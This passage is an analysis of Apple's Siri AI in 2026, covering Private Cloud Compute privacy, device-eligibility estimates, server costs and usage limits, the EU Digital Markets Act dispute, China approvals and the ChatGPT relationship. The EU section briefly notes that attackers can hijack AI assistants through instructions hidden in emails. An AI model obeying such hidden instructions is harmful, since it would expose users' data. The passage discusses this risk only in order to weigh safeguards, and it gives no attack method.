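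This delay matters because the June post is short. For example, it says two vendors must attest the most sensitive components, but not which vendors cover which component or how an iPhone checks the result. Apple also promised to publish all the software for the Google servers and to let researchers test live machines in a special mode. No independent study of those machines seems to have appeared, so almost all the evidence for the part of PCC that handles Siri AI's hardest requests still comes from Apple and its suppliers.

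### How other assistants use conversations

Even with these gaps, PCC offers stronger privacy than the typical consumer chatbot. Dittmar and colleagues, citing company policies from February 2026, write that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude store chat histories and use what people type to improve their models. Their brief comparison doesn't cover the settings that let users limit this. Users who choose those limits still depend on the company to respect them because, unlike PCC, these services don't let a user's phone check the server's software against a public log.

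Siri AI's conversation history stays in the user's iCloud account and on their devices, outside PCC. The device presumably has to send the relevant earlier messages again with each follow-up question.

Apple keeps no conversations on PCC, so it can't use them to see where its assistant fails and train the next model on those cases, as a company that stores conversations can. Dittmar and colleagues suggest that Apple's server model might perform worse because it doesn't learn from users' requests. Apple can pay testers or ask users to send feedback, but it can't collect millions of everyday conversations from PCC without breaking its promise not to keep them.

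Rivals can also adopt much of the same technology. Google says the improvements it made for Apple will benefit all its cloud customers, and InfoQ reports that Google has released open-source tools for sending encrypted prompts to protected servers. In September, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a protected memory layer for Private AI Compute, Google's similar system. The layer would keep a user's information on the server and make it available across devices. Apple's servers, by contrast, must delete a user's data as soon as they have answered the request.

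## How many devices can use Siri AI, and what it costs to run

Apple pays for the servers that handle Siri AI's harder requests, so its costs depend on how many people can use the assistant and how often they do. Apple has published neither number, but it does publish a count of active devices, which MacRumors (2026) reported in January as "more than 2.5 billion". On November 2, Apple (2026) announced that the count had reached a new high in every major product category and region, but gave no new total.

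### From 2.5 billion devices to those that qualify

Someone who owns an iPhone, a Mac and an Apple Watch can count three times in Apple's figure of 2.5 billion devices. If owners have two devices on average, the total is 1.25 billion people. Apple doesn't break the figure down by product or age, so outsiders have to estimate how many devices are new enough for Siri AI.

Siri AI can run on the first M1 Macs, from 2020, but not on the regular iPhone 15, from 2023. A Mac or iPad generally needs an M1 chip or later, and an iPhone has to be a 15 Pro or later. The likely reason for the difference is memory, since the regular iPhone 15 has 6 GB and every M1 Mac has at least 8 GB.

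Language also limits who can use Siri AI. After the October update, it supported English and five other languages, but not German, Hindi or Simplified Chinese. It is a little unclear where even the English version is available. John Ternus told analysts that the September launch was for "U.S. English users", but Rijo (2026), in *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%*, points out that Apple's October material for the new Apple TV listed English-language Siri AI in eight markets, including the UK, India and Australia. Rijo adds that the September release excluded children under 13.

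### An estimate for the iPhone

Apple no longer publishes how many iPhones it sells, only what it earns from them. Evans (2026), in *Apple Q4 financials*, gives iPhone revenue of $254.1 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended on September 26, up 21% on the year before. Fiscal 2025 therefore brought in about $210 billion. The estimate below also assumes:

- iPhone revenue of $200 billion in fiscal 2024, the first full year of the iPhone 15 Pro
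- an average price of between $850 and $1,000 per phone
- a rising share of phones new enough for Siri AI, because Apple was still selling many older models in 2024 but very few by 2026
- that 85% to 95% of the qualifying phones are still in use, by their first owner or a later one

| Fiscal year | Phones sold | Share new enough | Qualifying phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 200–235 million | 35–50% | 70–118 million |
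| 2025 | 210–247 million | 70–85% | 147–210 million |
| 2026 | 254–299 million | 90–100% | 229–299 million |
| Total sold | | | 446–627 million |
| Still in use | | | about 380–600 million |

Between 15% and 24% of Apple's active devices are probably iPhones that can run Siri AI. The lower half of that range looks more likely. The settlement over the delayed Siri features covers about 37 million qualifying phones that Apple and its resellers sold in the United States in less than ten months. If Americans buy a third of all iPhones, about 110 million qualifying phones were sold worldwide in that time, slightly fewer than the low estimate for fiscal 2025 implies for a period of the same length. The comparison is loose, though, because during the first three months only the iPhone 15 Pro models qualified.

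Many of these phones are in places where Apple doesn't offer Siri AI on iPhones. *Apple Intelligence llegará a China con iOS 27.3 tras dos años* (Luis A., 2026) reports that iPhones and iPads in the EU still lacked Siri AI in mid-October. Greater China accounted for 17% of Apple's revenue in fiscal 2026. The EU's share is less clear because Apple's European segment, which brought in 28% of revenue in the September quarter, also includes Britain, India, the Middle East and Africa. The next step assumes that 17% of the qualifying iPhones are in China and 10% to 20% are in the EU.

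Owners must also have installed iOS 27. Apple had apparently not published an adoption figure by early December, so the last row uses an assumed range of half to three quarters of owners.

| Group | Estimated number | Share of active devices |
|---|---|---|
| All active Apple devices | 2.5 billion | 100% |
| Qualifying iPhones in use | 380–600 million | 15–24% |
| Outside China and the EU | 240–440 million | 10–18% |
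| With iOS 27 installed | 120–330 million | 5–13% |

Even the last group includes phones without Siri AI, because some owners use an unsupported language and others may still be on the waitlist, whose length Apple hasn't disclosed. Counting Macs and iPads would add more devices than users, since many belong to people who already have a qualifying iPhone.

The strongest on-device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, is available to even fewer people because it needs 12 GB of memory, and nearly all iPhones with that much were sold in fiscal 2026. If they made up 40% to 60% of that year's sales, there are between 100 and 180 million of them, before subtracting those in China and the EU.

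These ranges are wide and rest on guesses about prices and product mix. A better sales figure could change them substantially, but is unlikely to bring them anywhere near 2.5 billion. The number of qualifying phones will grow as people replace old ones, by perhaps 200 million a year or more at the current rate of sales.

### Why China is still waiting

China restricts foreign AI technology, so Apple needed Chinese partners and government approval to offer any part of Apple Intelligence there. The first approval came in July 2026, with Alibaba and Baidu as the partners (Tate, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, 2026). Apple still needed permission for a consumer launch. In October, the industry ministry issued permits to add two of Alibaba's models, Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang, to iPhones, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December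 With iOS 27.3* (2026). Developers got a test version on November 3 (AppleInsider, *Apple Intelligence arrives in China via iOS 27.3 developer beta*, 2026).

Apple Intelligence is due for public release in China in December with iOS 27.3, but without Siri AI. MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) reports that Chinese users will get older features such as writing tools, photo clean-up, live translation and notification summaries. They will be able to type requests to the previous version of Siri, and Qwen will answer broader questions, as ChatGPT does elsewhere. The release covers only iPhones, because the iPad, Mac and Vision Pro need separate approvals.

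A phone sold in mainland China sends cloud requests to servers in China instead of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, and downloads a local filter for banned content. It keeps this version even when its owner travels abroad.

The models are probably the hardest obstacle for Siri AI in China, because they depend on Google and China has rules against foreign AI and requires local servers. Apple might have to rebuild the part of Siri AI that runs on servers around a Chinese model, then check that it still picks the right app actions and searches the user's data correctly. No release date for such a version has appeared.

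### One request per device per day

On the November 2 call, Ternus said that Siri receives "more than 2.5 billion requests every day". That averages about one request a day per active device.

The figure covers all Siri requests, as Rijo notes, not just those to Siri AI. It therefore includes requests from phones too old for the new assistant, such as setting a timer on an iPhone 12, and from iPhones in China and the EU. Ternus introduced the number by saying that Siri "has long been popular", which suggests that much of the volume comes from habits people formed before Siri AI.

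The total is consistent with almost any level of Siri AI use. If 100 million people made five Siri AI requests a day, they would account for a fifth of it, and 20 million people would account for 4%. According to Rijo's account of the call, Apple didn't reveal how many people use the new assistant, what fraction of its devices have it, or how much of the work goes to servers. It does not seem to have published a user count since. Requests also can't be compared with the user numbers that rival assistants report.

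Apple has not said how many people use Siri AI, so no public figure supports the main claim for its strategy, that people will use an assistant that comes with their phone. The number may well be unimpressive while the product is new and in beta, and Apple may prefer to wait until the waitlist is gone before publishing it.

### Why each server request costs Apple money

When Siri AI processes a request on the phone itself, the owner has already paid for the chip and pays for the electricity. Each additional request costs Apple almost nothing, so it can afford to offer unlimited requests.

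Each request handled on a server uses power, as well as chips and memory that Apple has to own or rent. A server can process many requests at once, but the number is limited, and Apple needs enough servers for the busiest hour of the day. Requests with longer inputs or answers cost more because the model has to process more tokens. 9to5Mac gives lower server costs and privacy as two reasons for Apple to do as much as possible on the device.

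Apple hasn't said what a server request costs. If each one cost a tenth of a cent, a billion requests a day would cost $365 million a year, which Apple could absorb without much trouble. At one cent each, they would cost $3.65 billion a year. That would add about 12% to the cost of running Apple's Services business, which is roughly $30 billion a year if the September quarter is typical.

AI use adds to most software companies' server bills. A chatbot company can charge heavy users a monthly fee, but Apple includes Siri AI in the price of a device that the user may have bought three years ago. An owner who starts using it on an iPhone 15 Pro adds to Apple's server bill but pays Apple nothing extra unless they buy a subscription.

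Running a bigger model on the phone also costs Apple money upfront, because the phone needs more memory, and memory has become expensive. Ternus called the price increases "unprecedented" and expects them to continue after the December quarter. Moving work from servers to phones would therefore cut Apple's running costs but make every new phone more expensive to build, whether or not its owner uses Siri.

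### Limits first, extra capacity later

Apple manages server costs by limiting use and charging for more. In June it said that image generation and some other features had daily limits because they relied on "powerful server models", and that most plans for iCloud+, its paid storage service, would include higher limits. MacRumors' *iCloud+ Subscribers Get Higher Apple Intelligence Usage Limits in iOS 27* (2026) inferred from the word "most" that the cheapest plan, at $0.99 a month, might not qualify.

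In September, Apple said the limits would also cover Siri AI. Its support page lists Siri AI alongside photo editing, the Image Playground picture generator, cloud models in the Shortcuts automation app, and other companies' apps that use Private Cloud Compute. Someone who reaches a limit has to wait for a "time out period" before using that feature again. The limit can vary with the complexity of the request and demand on the system.

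The page says Apple will introduce these limits "in the future" and offer more access "for a fee". Reporters described the limits as daily, including in MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print* (2026), but Apple hasn't given the number of requests, the length of the wait or the price. 9to5Mac noticed the same gaps in September. Apple's usage terms let it change the limits at any time and slow down anyone whose use it considers excessive.

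In November, Ternus said that the paid access would come through iCloud+, according to *Apple Plans Paid Expanded Access for Heavier Siri AI Cloud Use* (Quintet, 2026). Apple may sort its customers as it does in the Home app, where AI summaries of security-camera video work with one camera on the 2 TB plan, two on the 6 TB plan and five on the 12 TB plan.

App developers benefit from the same arrangement. In Apple's June session on its server model, an engineer said developers pay nothing for the tokens their apps use, because usage counts against each user's daily limit, which the user can raise with iCloud+. Apple offers this only for apps with fewer than two million downloads, so it avoids paying for requests from the most popular apps. It hasn't said whether requests from eligible apps also count against the user's Siri AI allowance.

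A usage limit matters more for an assistant than for a picture generator, because an assistant that stops answering in the afternoon is hard to depend on. Simple requests could presumably still run on the device. The limit would most likely affect the difficult questions that go to the server models, which users might otherwise ask ChatGPT.

### Where the cost appears in Apple's accounts

Kevan Parekh, Apple's finance chief, told analysts that the cloud costs of Siri AI would count as part of the cost of Services, the division that includes iCloud and the App Store (quoted in Snell, 2026, *He admit it!*). Services is Apple's most profitable division. In *AI*, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), who is not related to Kevan, calculates that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what it sells, was about 76% in the September quarter.

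Apple will also treat part of the price of each new device as payment for Siri AI and record that revenue over the device's expected life, as it already does for Maps, iCloud and the old Siri. Apple hasn't published the amounts, but if it assigned a hypothetical $20 of a $1,000 phone to Siri AI and expected the phone to last four years, it would record $980 at the sale and $5 in each of the four years. The change starts with the December quarter and lowers reported revenue at first, because Apple records some of each sale later.

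Rijo reports that Apple also forecast operating expenses of $20.4 billion to $20.8 billion for the December quarter, which is $2.0 billion to $2.4 billion (11% to 13%) more than a year earlier. Kevan Parekh attributed the rise to research and development, "in particular AI". Operating expenses cover research, marketing and administration for the whole company, while the servers that answer users' requests come under the cost of Services, so the forecast does not show how much Siri AI costs to run.

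Apple's research spending had already risen about 32% in fiscal 2026, by $11.22 billion to $45.77 billion, according to a MacRumors report quoted in *Apple's Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026). Apple doesn't report AI spending separately from its other research, which includes chips and a folding phone.

Apple spends far less on buildings and equipment than other large technology companies. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Apple, Adding It Up*, found capital spending of $9.0 billion for the whole year in Apple's annual report, while Oracle spent $28.5 billion in a single quarter. Apple's AI costs appear largely as rent and licenses, with commitments running to 2030. The reported fee to Google, about $1 billion a year, would be roughly 0.2% of Apple's revenue.

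Renting suits a company that doesn't know how popular its assistant will be, because the company avoids paying for data centers it might leave half unused. It suits Apple less well if Siri AI succeeds, because Apple may have to rent more computing as requests grow, whereas a company that owns a data center can spread its cost over more requests until it reaches capacity.

### What investors wanted to know

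Apple's shares closed at $338.32 on November 2, down 1.8% before the results came out. After the release, they were up 0.14% at 5:17 p.m., seventeen minutes into the call (MacDailyNews, 2026). Then Apple gave its forecast, and the shares fell by as much as 4% in after-hours trading, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Michael Parekh. For a company worth $4.9 trillion, a 4% fall is a loss of nearly $200 billion in market value.

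Siri AI accounts for at most part of the expected fall in Apple's gross margin. Apple forecast a margin of 45% to 46% for the December quarter, down from 47.9% in the September quarter, which included about one percentage point from tariff refunds. It also expected Services revenue to grow by 8% to 9%, below the 10.7% analysts had hoped for. Snell attributes the fall in the margin entirely to memory prices. *Apple’s new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Apple also cited the cost of expanding Siri AI. Kevan Parekh said the assistant would affect the margin but didn't say by how much, and memory prices are very likely the larger factor.

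Analysts pressed Ternus on how Apple would make money from AI. He wouldn't describe future subscriptions but saw "lots of opportunities", according to *Apple's stock drops as new CEO John Ternus delivers his first earnings* (Wheatley, 2026). They also asked about AI agents such as Meta's Muse, which can shop or check bank statements on their own. Ternus conceded that Siri AI is "primarily request-based today" but said its design leaves room to grow. The investor Gene Munster wrote afterward that Apple didn't want to talk about personal agents, which he called "the biggest risk to the Apple ecosystem".

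Some investors like Apple because it has spent so little on AI. Jacob Bourne of the research firm Emarketer told SiliconANGLE that a "tepid approach" to AI infrastructure had protected Apple's cash flow. Martin Yang at Oppenheimer estimated that the shares were trading at about 36 times the next year's expected earnings, a high price for a company with slow profit growth. These investors could lose patience if server costs rise before Siri AI earns anything.

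When Ternus gave examples of how Siri AI might make money, he started with hardware, saying that the assistant gives people "a compelling reason for upgrading or switching". iPhone revenue rose by 21% in Apple's latest fiscal year, but Siri AI was on general release for less than two weeks of that year, so the increase is not evidence for his claim. Revenue grew fastest in Greater China, by 28%, even though mainland customers had no Apple Intelligence.

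## Why Siri AI is missing from iPhones in the European Union

Apple already offers Siri AI in the European Union on the Mac and the Vision Pro, but it is keeping the assistant off iPhones and iPads there because of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 competition law. Nobody has banned Siri AI in the EU, whereas in China Apple needs permission before it can offer it at all. If 10% to 20% of the world's qualifying iPhones are in the EU, the dispute affects between 38 and 120 million phones.

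### What the law requires

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) places special duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose widely used platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which platforms count, and Apple's include iOS and iPadOS.

Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective access to "the same hardware and software features" that its own services can use, which the law calls interoperability. According to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, the existing duties also cover AI that a gatekeeper builds into a designated platform. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a breach, or up to 20% for repeated breaches. Apple's maximum fine for a first breach would exceed $25 billion, based on last year's iPhone revenue alone.

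The extent of Apple's duty depends on what its own service can do. A Siri that only chatted would create few new obligations, because rival chatbots can already chat on an iPhone. Siri AI also searches messages, reads the screen and acts inside apps, and Apple keeps much of the access needed for these tasks to itself.

In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Scott Morton (2026) argues that Google's role in the models does not change Apple's duty, because Apple controls the operating system and decides how the parts fit together.

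### What equal access would mean for an assistant

The European Commission has not published a list of the iPhone functions that Apple would have to open. The nearest guide is its decision of July 16, 2026 on Google's Android, where Gemini has similar privileges. The Commission's question-and-answer page, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, lists four groups of features, 11 in all, that Google must share with rival assistants. The middle column of the table below is an inference from how Siri AI works.

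| Kind of access | What Siri AI uses on an iPhone | What Google must open on Android |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | "Hey Siri", the side button, a swipe from the top of the screen | A long press of the home button, and wake words |
| Context | The Spotlight index and the screen | App data stored on the device, the screen, and live input from the microphone and camera |
| Actions | Actions that apps have declared to the system | Declared actions, system settings, and control of apps through their screens |
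| Computing | On-device models | On-device models and the ability to run in the background |

If ChatGPT had the same access as Siri AI and the iPhone owner's consent, it could find a friend's restaurant recommendation in Messages, as Siri AI does, and then send the friend an invitation.

Article 6(7) requires Apple to give rivals the same features that its own services have. Siri AI mostly works through actions that developers have declared in advance, so on a plain reading Apple would have to give rivals those declared actions, not free control of every app. Google, by contrast, has to let rivals operate apps by imitating a user's taps because Gemini can do so.

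### Why the Mac and the Vision Pro are different

According to Lefebvre's *Siri AI en Europe* (2026), Siri AI is available on some Apple devices in the EU and missing from others because the Commission has not designated macOS or visionOS, the Vision Pro's operating system. Apple can therefore offer the assistant on those systems without opening anything to competitors. Siri AI is unavailable on the Apple Watch in the EU because the watch needs a paired iPhone that has it. Apple has also held back HomeView, a smart-home display it released elsewhere in November, according to trend's *KI-Siri* (2026).

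The exception has given Apple's critics an argument, because the Mac has always been fairly open and people already run other companies' AI assistants on it. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* says Apple's privacy concerns therefore ring "a little hollow". The comparison shows that Apple can accept the risk on some of its products. But the Mac is only a partial test of Apple's stated concerns, because the DMA doesn't require Apple to give those Mac assistants its own index of personal data, and far more people carry an iPhone than own a Mac.

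### Apple's account

Apple explained the delay in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), published on June 8, the day it announced Siri AI. It writes that regulators rejected every solution it proposed over several months. Apple says that under their "extreme interpretation" of the law, it would have to give any virtual assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. According to Apple, such an assistant could read and send messages, buy things and open files without the user's "ongoing visibility and control". Apple adds that researchers have shown how attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

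Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, went further in an interview with the French site Numerama, which Pixel Envy quotes in translation. He warned that a third party could read all of a user's messages and delete their photos without the user knowing or agreeing. Apple also suggested that advertisers would use AI to access the data.

Apple says it designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, that would let other assistants safely use the same capabilities as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU first and then introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months, but the Commission refused. Apple has not published the design, so outsiders can't tell what the intermediary would have allowed or blocked.

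### The Commission's account

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied the next day. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA stops Apple from introducing new products. He said Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a way to comply. He called the exemption impossible because other assistants could not have competed equally with Siri AI for iPhone users during that time. He compared the Commission to a police officer, who can't exempt a driver from the speed limit.

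Regnier also said that Apple was "simply unable to develop interoperability solutions" that met essential EU privacy and security standards. A written statement in Neowin's *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU* (2026) similarly says that Apple "did not develop proposals for DMA compliant interoperability solutions".

In its general guidance, the European Commission likewise writes that Article 6(7) doesn't prohibit gatekeepers from introducing products, and that they alone decide whether to do so.

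### One plan, two descriptions

These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Both describe an 18-month period when Siri AI would have been on EU iPhones but its rivals would not yet have had the same access. Apple calls this a gradual rollout, and the Commission calls it an exemption. The statement that Apple developed no compliant proposal may mean that the Commission saw the Trusted System Agent and judged that it did not comply.

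Apple made the decision, as Regnier says, but the Commission had left it only two lawful options. It could give rivals equal access from the first day or not launch in the EU. Building that access takes time, so the fact that "nothing prohibits a launch" did little to help Apple, which wanted to launch in September.

The Commission has also been more patient with Google than the speed-limit comparison suggests. Its July decision gives Google a little over a year, until August 1, 2027, to open most of the Android features, and until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time. Apple's 18 months fall between those two deadlines. In the meantime, Gemini stays on Android phones and keeps most of its privileges.

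The cases differ in that Gemini already had its advantage when the Commission stepped in, whereas Apple was asking for approval to create a new one. Google's deadlines are also binding, and it isn't public whether Apple offered to accept binding deadlines. Still, the Android decision makes it hard to argue that a transition period is ruled out in principle.

### Is the danger in the access or in the permission?

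Apple's warning combines two dangers that need different remedies. The company that makes an assistant may misuse users' data, for example by keeping copies of their messages for advertising. Even if the company is honest, an outsider may hijack the assistant with instructions hidden in an email.

Siri AI is already vulnerable to hijacking, and any rival with equal access would be too. Asking users for permission does little to prevent this, because an attacker can trick even a reputable assistant after the user has knowingly chosen it. Checking each action does help, as with the confirmations that Siri AI requires for risky steps. If rivals had to act through the same system, Apple could apply the same check to them, and users would keep some of the control that Apple says they would lose.

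Apple has a stronger case against letting rival assistants read a user's messages. A rival would probably send the messages to its own servers, which may lack the protections of Private Cloud Compute, and Apple couldn't check what happened to them there. The friends who wrote the messages would not have agreed to this, even if the user had.

Scott Morton thinks the privacy argument fails altogether. She argues that users are asking for an assistant that reads their email, that Apple has in effect already let Google offer AI services on the iPhone, and that Apple could set standards for the companies that want access. User demand doesn't show that the service is safe, and the point about Google is weak because Apple designed its servers so that Google can't read the requests. Her point about standards is persuasive, and the Commission took a similar approach in its Android decision.

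### What a compromise could look like

On Android, users must consent before an assistant can access any of the 11 features. App data stored on the phone is available only if the app and the user both allow it. For five sensitive features, including stored app data and actions inside apps, Google may also require assistants to meet privacy and security standards. Google and independent bodies will certify the assistants and must decide each application within four weeks. This access is much narrower than the "nearly unlimited access" for "any AI system" that Apple described in June.

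Apple had some reason for its pessimism at the time, though. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, compares the Android decision with an earlier Apple decision on how the iPhone must work with other companies' devices. In the Apple decision, the Commission wrote that the choice of who benefits "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". It accepted only threats to system integrity as grounds for a restriction, and said that lawmakers had considered and rejected security and data protection as separate grounds. A company reading that text in the spring of 2026 could reasonably have expected the Commission to refuse a certification scheme. The analysis calls the Commission's change of position a "blatant contradiction", and suggests that the Commission now sees AI agents as riskier than headphones or watches.

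Certification also has drawbacks. Google will help decide which of its competitors get the five restricted features, which are almost exactly the ones a rival needs most. One criterion is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is harder to measure than whether a software connection works. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm to users. If the Commission applied the same scheme to the iPhone, Apple could legitimately keep out dangerous assistants, but it would also have many opportunities to slow down good ones.

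According to trend, Apple has also proposed letting other companies' models answer requests that draw on the user's data, provided that, like Private Cloud Compute, they keep none of it. Apple said in the summer that the Commission had not taken up the proposal but that the offer remained open.

This rule directly addresses the risk that a rival hoards personal data, but it would also require rivals to adopt Apple's own design. For instance, a strict ban on keeping data could stop ChatGPT from remembering anything it learned from the phone, while Siri AI keeps its conversation history in the user's iCloud account. Equal treatment would depend on whether rivals could offer a similar history.

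The simplest compromise would be a Siri AI with fewer features. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) argues that Apple could have launched the assistant in the EU without some of its extras. A version that answered questions from the web without accessing personal data or other apps would need little privileged access, so Apple would have little to share. But Apple would then be offering another chatbot and competing mainly on the strength of its model.

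### Where things stood in December 2026

As of December 8, Siri AI was still unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and Apple had given no launch date. At the opening of a developer center in Berlin, Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, said that the company wants to make Siri AI available to everyone in a way that protects privacy and security, and is working on it. The title of trend's December 8 report overstated this as the announcement of an EU launch.

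The tone has improved since June. On June 30 Tim Cook, then still chief executive, held a video call with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technology. An EU spokesperson called it "constructive", but Stanciuc (2026) observed in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* that neither side said what they had agreed on, and it probably wasn't much. By late October Apple was using the same word. mobiFlip reported that a journalist who attended an Apple event that month heard that the situation was more promising than Apple's official wording suggested.

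The launch dates suggested so far are guesses. In early October, Mark Gurman of Bloomberg thought a delay of about five months was the best case, which would put the launch in March 2027 at the earliest (van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*). mobiFlip's writer expects it in spring 2027, with iOS 27.5, but only as a hunch.

No formal case covers Siri AI. The European Commission lists two decisions on how Apple must open iOS and iPadOS, but one is about connected devices and the other is about how developers request access. No court case over the assistant seems to have begun either. The Commission could open a specification proceeding, as it did for Android, and would then have six months to specify what Apple must do as a gatekeeper. The decision would carry no fine. If the proceeding opened in December, the decision would be due in June 2027, so a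 spring launch would depend on an informal agreement.

Gurman suspects that Apple is holding Siri AI back partly so that disappointed customers will pressure the Commission. Apple has not confirmed this, and its behavior so far fits both that explanation and a sincere worry about privacy. According to eWeek's *Apple Delays New Siri AI for EU iPhone Users Over DMA Dispute* (2026), Apple also cited the DMA when it delayed Apple Intelligence in the EU in 2024, then released it there months later after more talks. The delay also hurts Apple less while Siri AI is still in beta and doesn't support German, the EU's most common first language.

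Some critics blame the DMA itself. Markeviciute (2026), writing for EU Tech Loop and Euronews, says a growing number of technology companies delay or withhold features in the EU, and asks what consumers measurably gain from the law. The Commission's Q&A gives one answer, Mozilla's report that use of its Firefox browser on iPhones roughly doubled in France and Germany after the DMA forced Apple to show users a choice of browsers. Firefox probably started from a small share, so the doubling shows that some people will switch when a rival becomes easier to choose, but not that most will.

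### What Apple would have to share

Equal treatment would give other assistants access to Messages and the screen, where Siri AI's advantage over them is clearest. A European who preferred ChatGPT's answers could then get answers from it based on the same messages that Siri AI searches, without having to switch to Siri AI.

Apple would keep some advantages. Siri AI would still come with the phone, and Private Cloud Compute would still offer stronger privacy than most rivals do. Many people would never install another assistant or let it read their messages. But without exclusive access, Apple would have to win over everyone else with the quality of its answers and its record on privacy.

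The law applies only in the EU, and Apple described the Trusted System Agent as a solution for devices there. Other countries could copy the rule, which is a risk for Apple. Scott Morton names Australia, Korea, Japan and Brazil as active regulators that might. Once Apple had built safe access for European users, it would also find it harder to tell regulators elsewhere that such access can't be safe.

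Apple will also have more to lose by keeping Siri AI out of the EU. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone, and by August 2027 they should be able to choose among several assistants that can read their screens and act in their apps. Scott Morton expects Apple could then lose market share in Europe. The Commission can't fine Apple for declining to launch a product, so competition from Android phones may do more than regulators to bring Siri AI to European iPhones.

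## ChatGPT and other rivals on Apple's devices

Outside the EU, Apple decides how much access rival assistants have to the iPhone. Since December 2024, it has let Siri pass questions to one of them, ChatGPT. OpenAI also competes with Siri through its own iPhone app, and Apple and OpenAI are now in litigation with each other.

### The hand-off that began in 2024

The old Siri couldn't answer most open questions, so Apple connected it to ChatGPT, which could. When a request was too hard, Siri offered to ask ChatGPT. If the user agreed, the phone sent OpenAI the question, with any photo or document it concerned, and Siri presented the reply. Users first had to turn the feature on in several steps and consent to sending their requests to an outside company, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI визнала слабкий попит на ChatGPT в інтеграції із Siri* (2026).

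Apple set out the privacy terms when it announced its partnership with OpenAI in June 2024. For people without a ChatGPT account, Apple hides their IP addresses and OpenAI agrees not to store their requests. If people link an account, ChatGPT's ordinary data policies apply. In both cases, the requests go outside Private Cloud Compute and aren't covered by its checks.

OpenAI probably received far fewer requests through Siri than Siri's popularity suggests. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which sued Apple and OpenAI over their deal, assumed that these requests would give ChatGPT a huge supply of training data. Apple replied that "not all Siri requests" become ChatGPT prompts that OpenAI can train on, even among users who have opted in, according to the October 2025 article *OpenAI mocks Musk’s math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration*.

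### ChatGPT in the new Siri app

The Siri app in iOS 27 opens with Siri AI. To switch to ChatGPT, the user presses and holds the text field, taps "Ask…" and picks it from a small menu (Mendes, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, June 2026).

ChatGPT used to answer open questions that Siri couldn't. Siri AI can answer them itself, so ChatGPT is now an alternative that users have to find by holding down the text field. Users who know to do this probably already like ChatGPT and may well have its app.

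In the June test version, the menu offered only Siri and ChatGPT. The contract doesn't require this limit. OpenAI asked for two years of exclusivity and Apple refused, according to MacDailyNews' *OpenAI says Apple’s ChatGPT integration 'dramatically underperformed'* (2026). Apple also told a court that it intended to work with other chatbots (MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal* (2025)). But xAI says it asked Apple to include its chatbot, Grok, and Apple declined.

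Gemini, Claude and Grok are all available as ordinary iPhone apps, so people can use them without going through Siri. Most iPhones that can run Siri AI have an Action button, which the owner can set to open another assistant. In Japan, where a new competition law applies, owners can also reassign the side button that normally starts Siri. Either button can then open a rival assistant with one press, but only if the owner changes the setting.

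### What OpenAI got from the deal

OpenAI hoped that Apple's brand would create a "halo effect" and bring in paying subscribers. But according to its court filing of September 23, 2026, OpenAI cut its forecast of extra weekly users a month after the launch, and by the summer of 2025 it considered the integration "dramatically underperforming".

The filing cites the setup process as one reason. OpenAI also blamed weak interest in Apple's AI features generally, writing that "Apple Intelligence saw minimal usage" (TechRadar, *‘Apple Intelligence saw minimal usage’*).

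OpenAI had a strong motive to describe the deal as a failure. It was defending itself against xAI's claim that the partnership shut out competitors, and that claim is weaker if few people use the feature. Smartmania's *Propadák jako alibi?* ("A flop as an alibi?", 2026) makes this point and notes that the key usage figures are blacked out. OpenAI also argued that its market share was falling at the time, as Google, Anthropic, Meta and Grok gained users (凤凰网's *关系是这样破裂的？* (2026)).

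Still, the account is believable. OpenAI lowered its forecast in January 2025, seven months before xAI sued, so it didn't lower it to win the case. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was unhappy with the number of new subscribers and had hired an outside law firm to consider its options against Apple, including a formal notice of breach of contract (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly mulls taking Apple to court over ChatGPT’s Siri integration* (2026)).

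If OpenAI's account is right, it is awkward for Apple too. Both the old Apple Intelligence and the ChatGPT hand-off came with phones that people already owned, yet most owners seem to have ignored them. Siri AI removes some of the causes, since it answers questions without asking permission to involve another company. But it has a waitlist, so people have to request access before they can get into the habit of using it.

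### From partners to opponents

OpenAI doesn't seem to have carried out its threat to sue. Apple sued first, on July 10, 2026, in a federal court in California. The defendants are OpenAI, its hardware startup io Products and two former Apple employees, according to Law360's *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft*. Apple accuses them of a coordinated scheme to take its confidential information. In the complaint, quoted in *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets* (Zimmermann, 2026), Apple raises the concern that OpenAI used the material to "jumpstart its hardware efforts".

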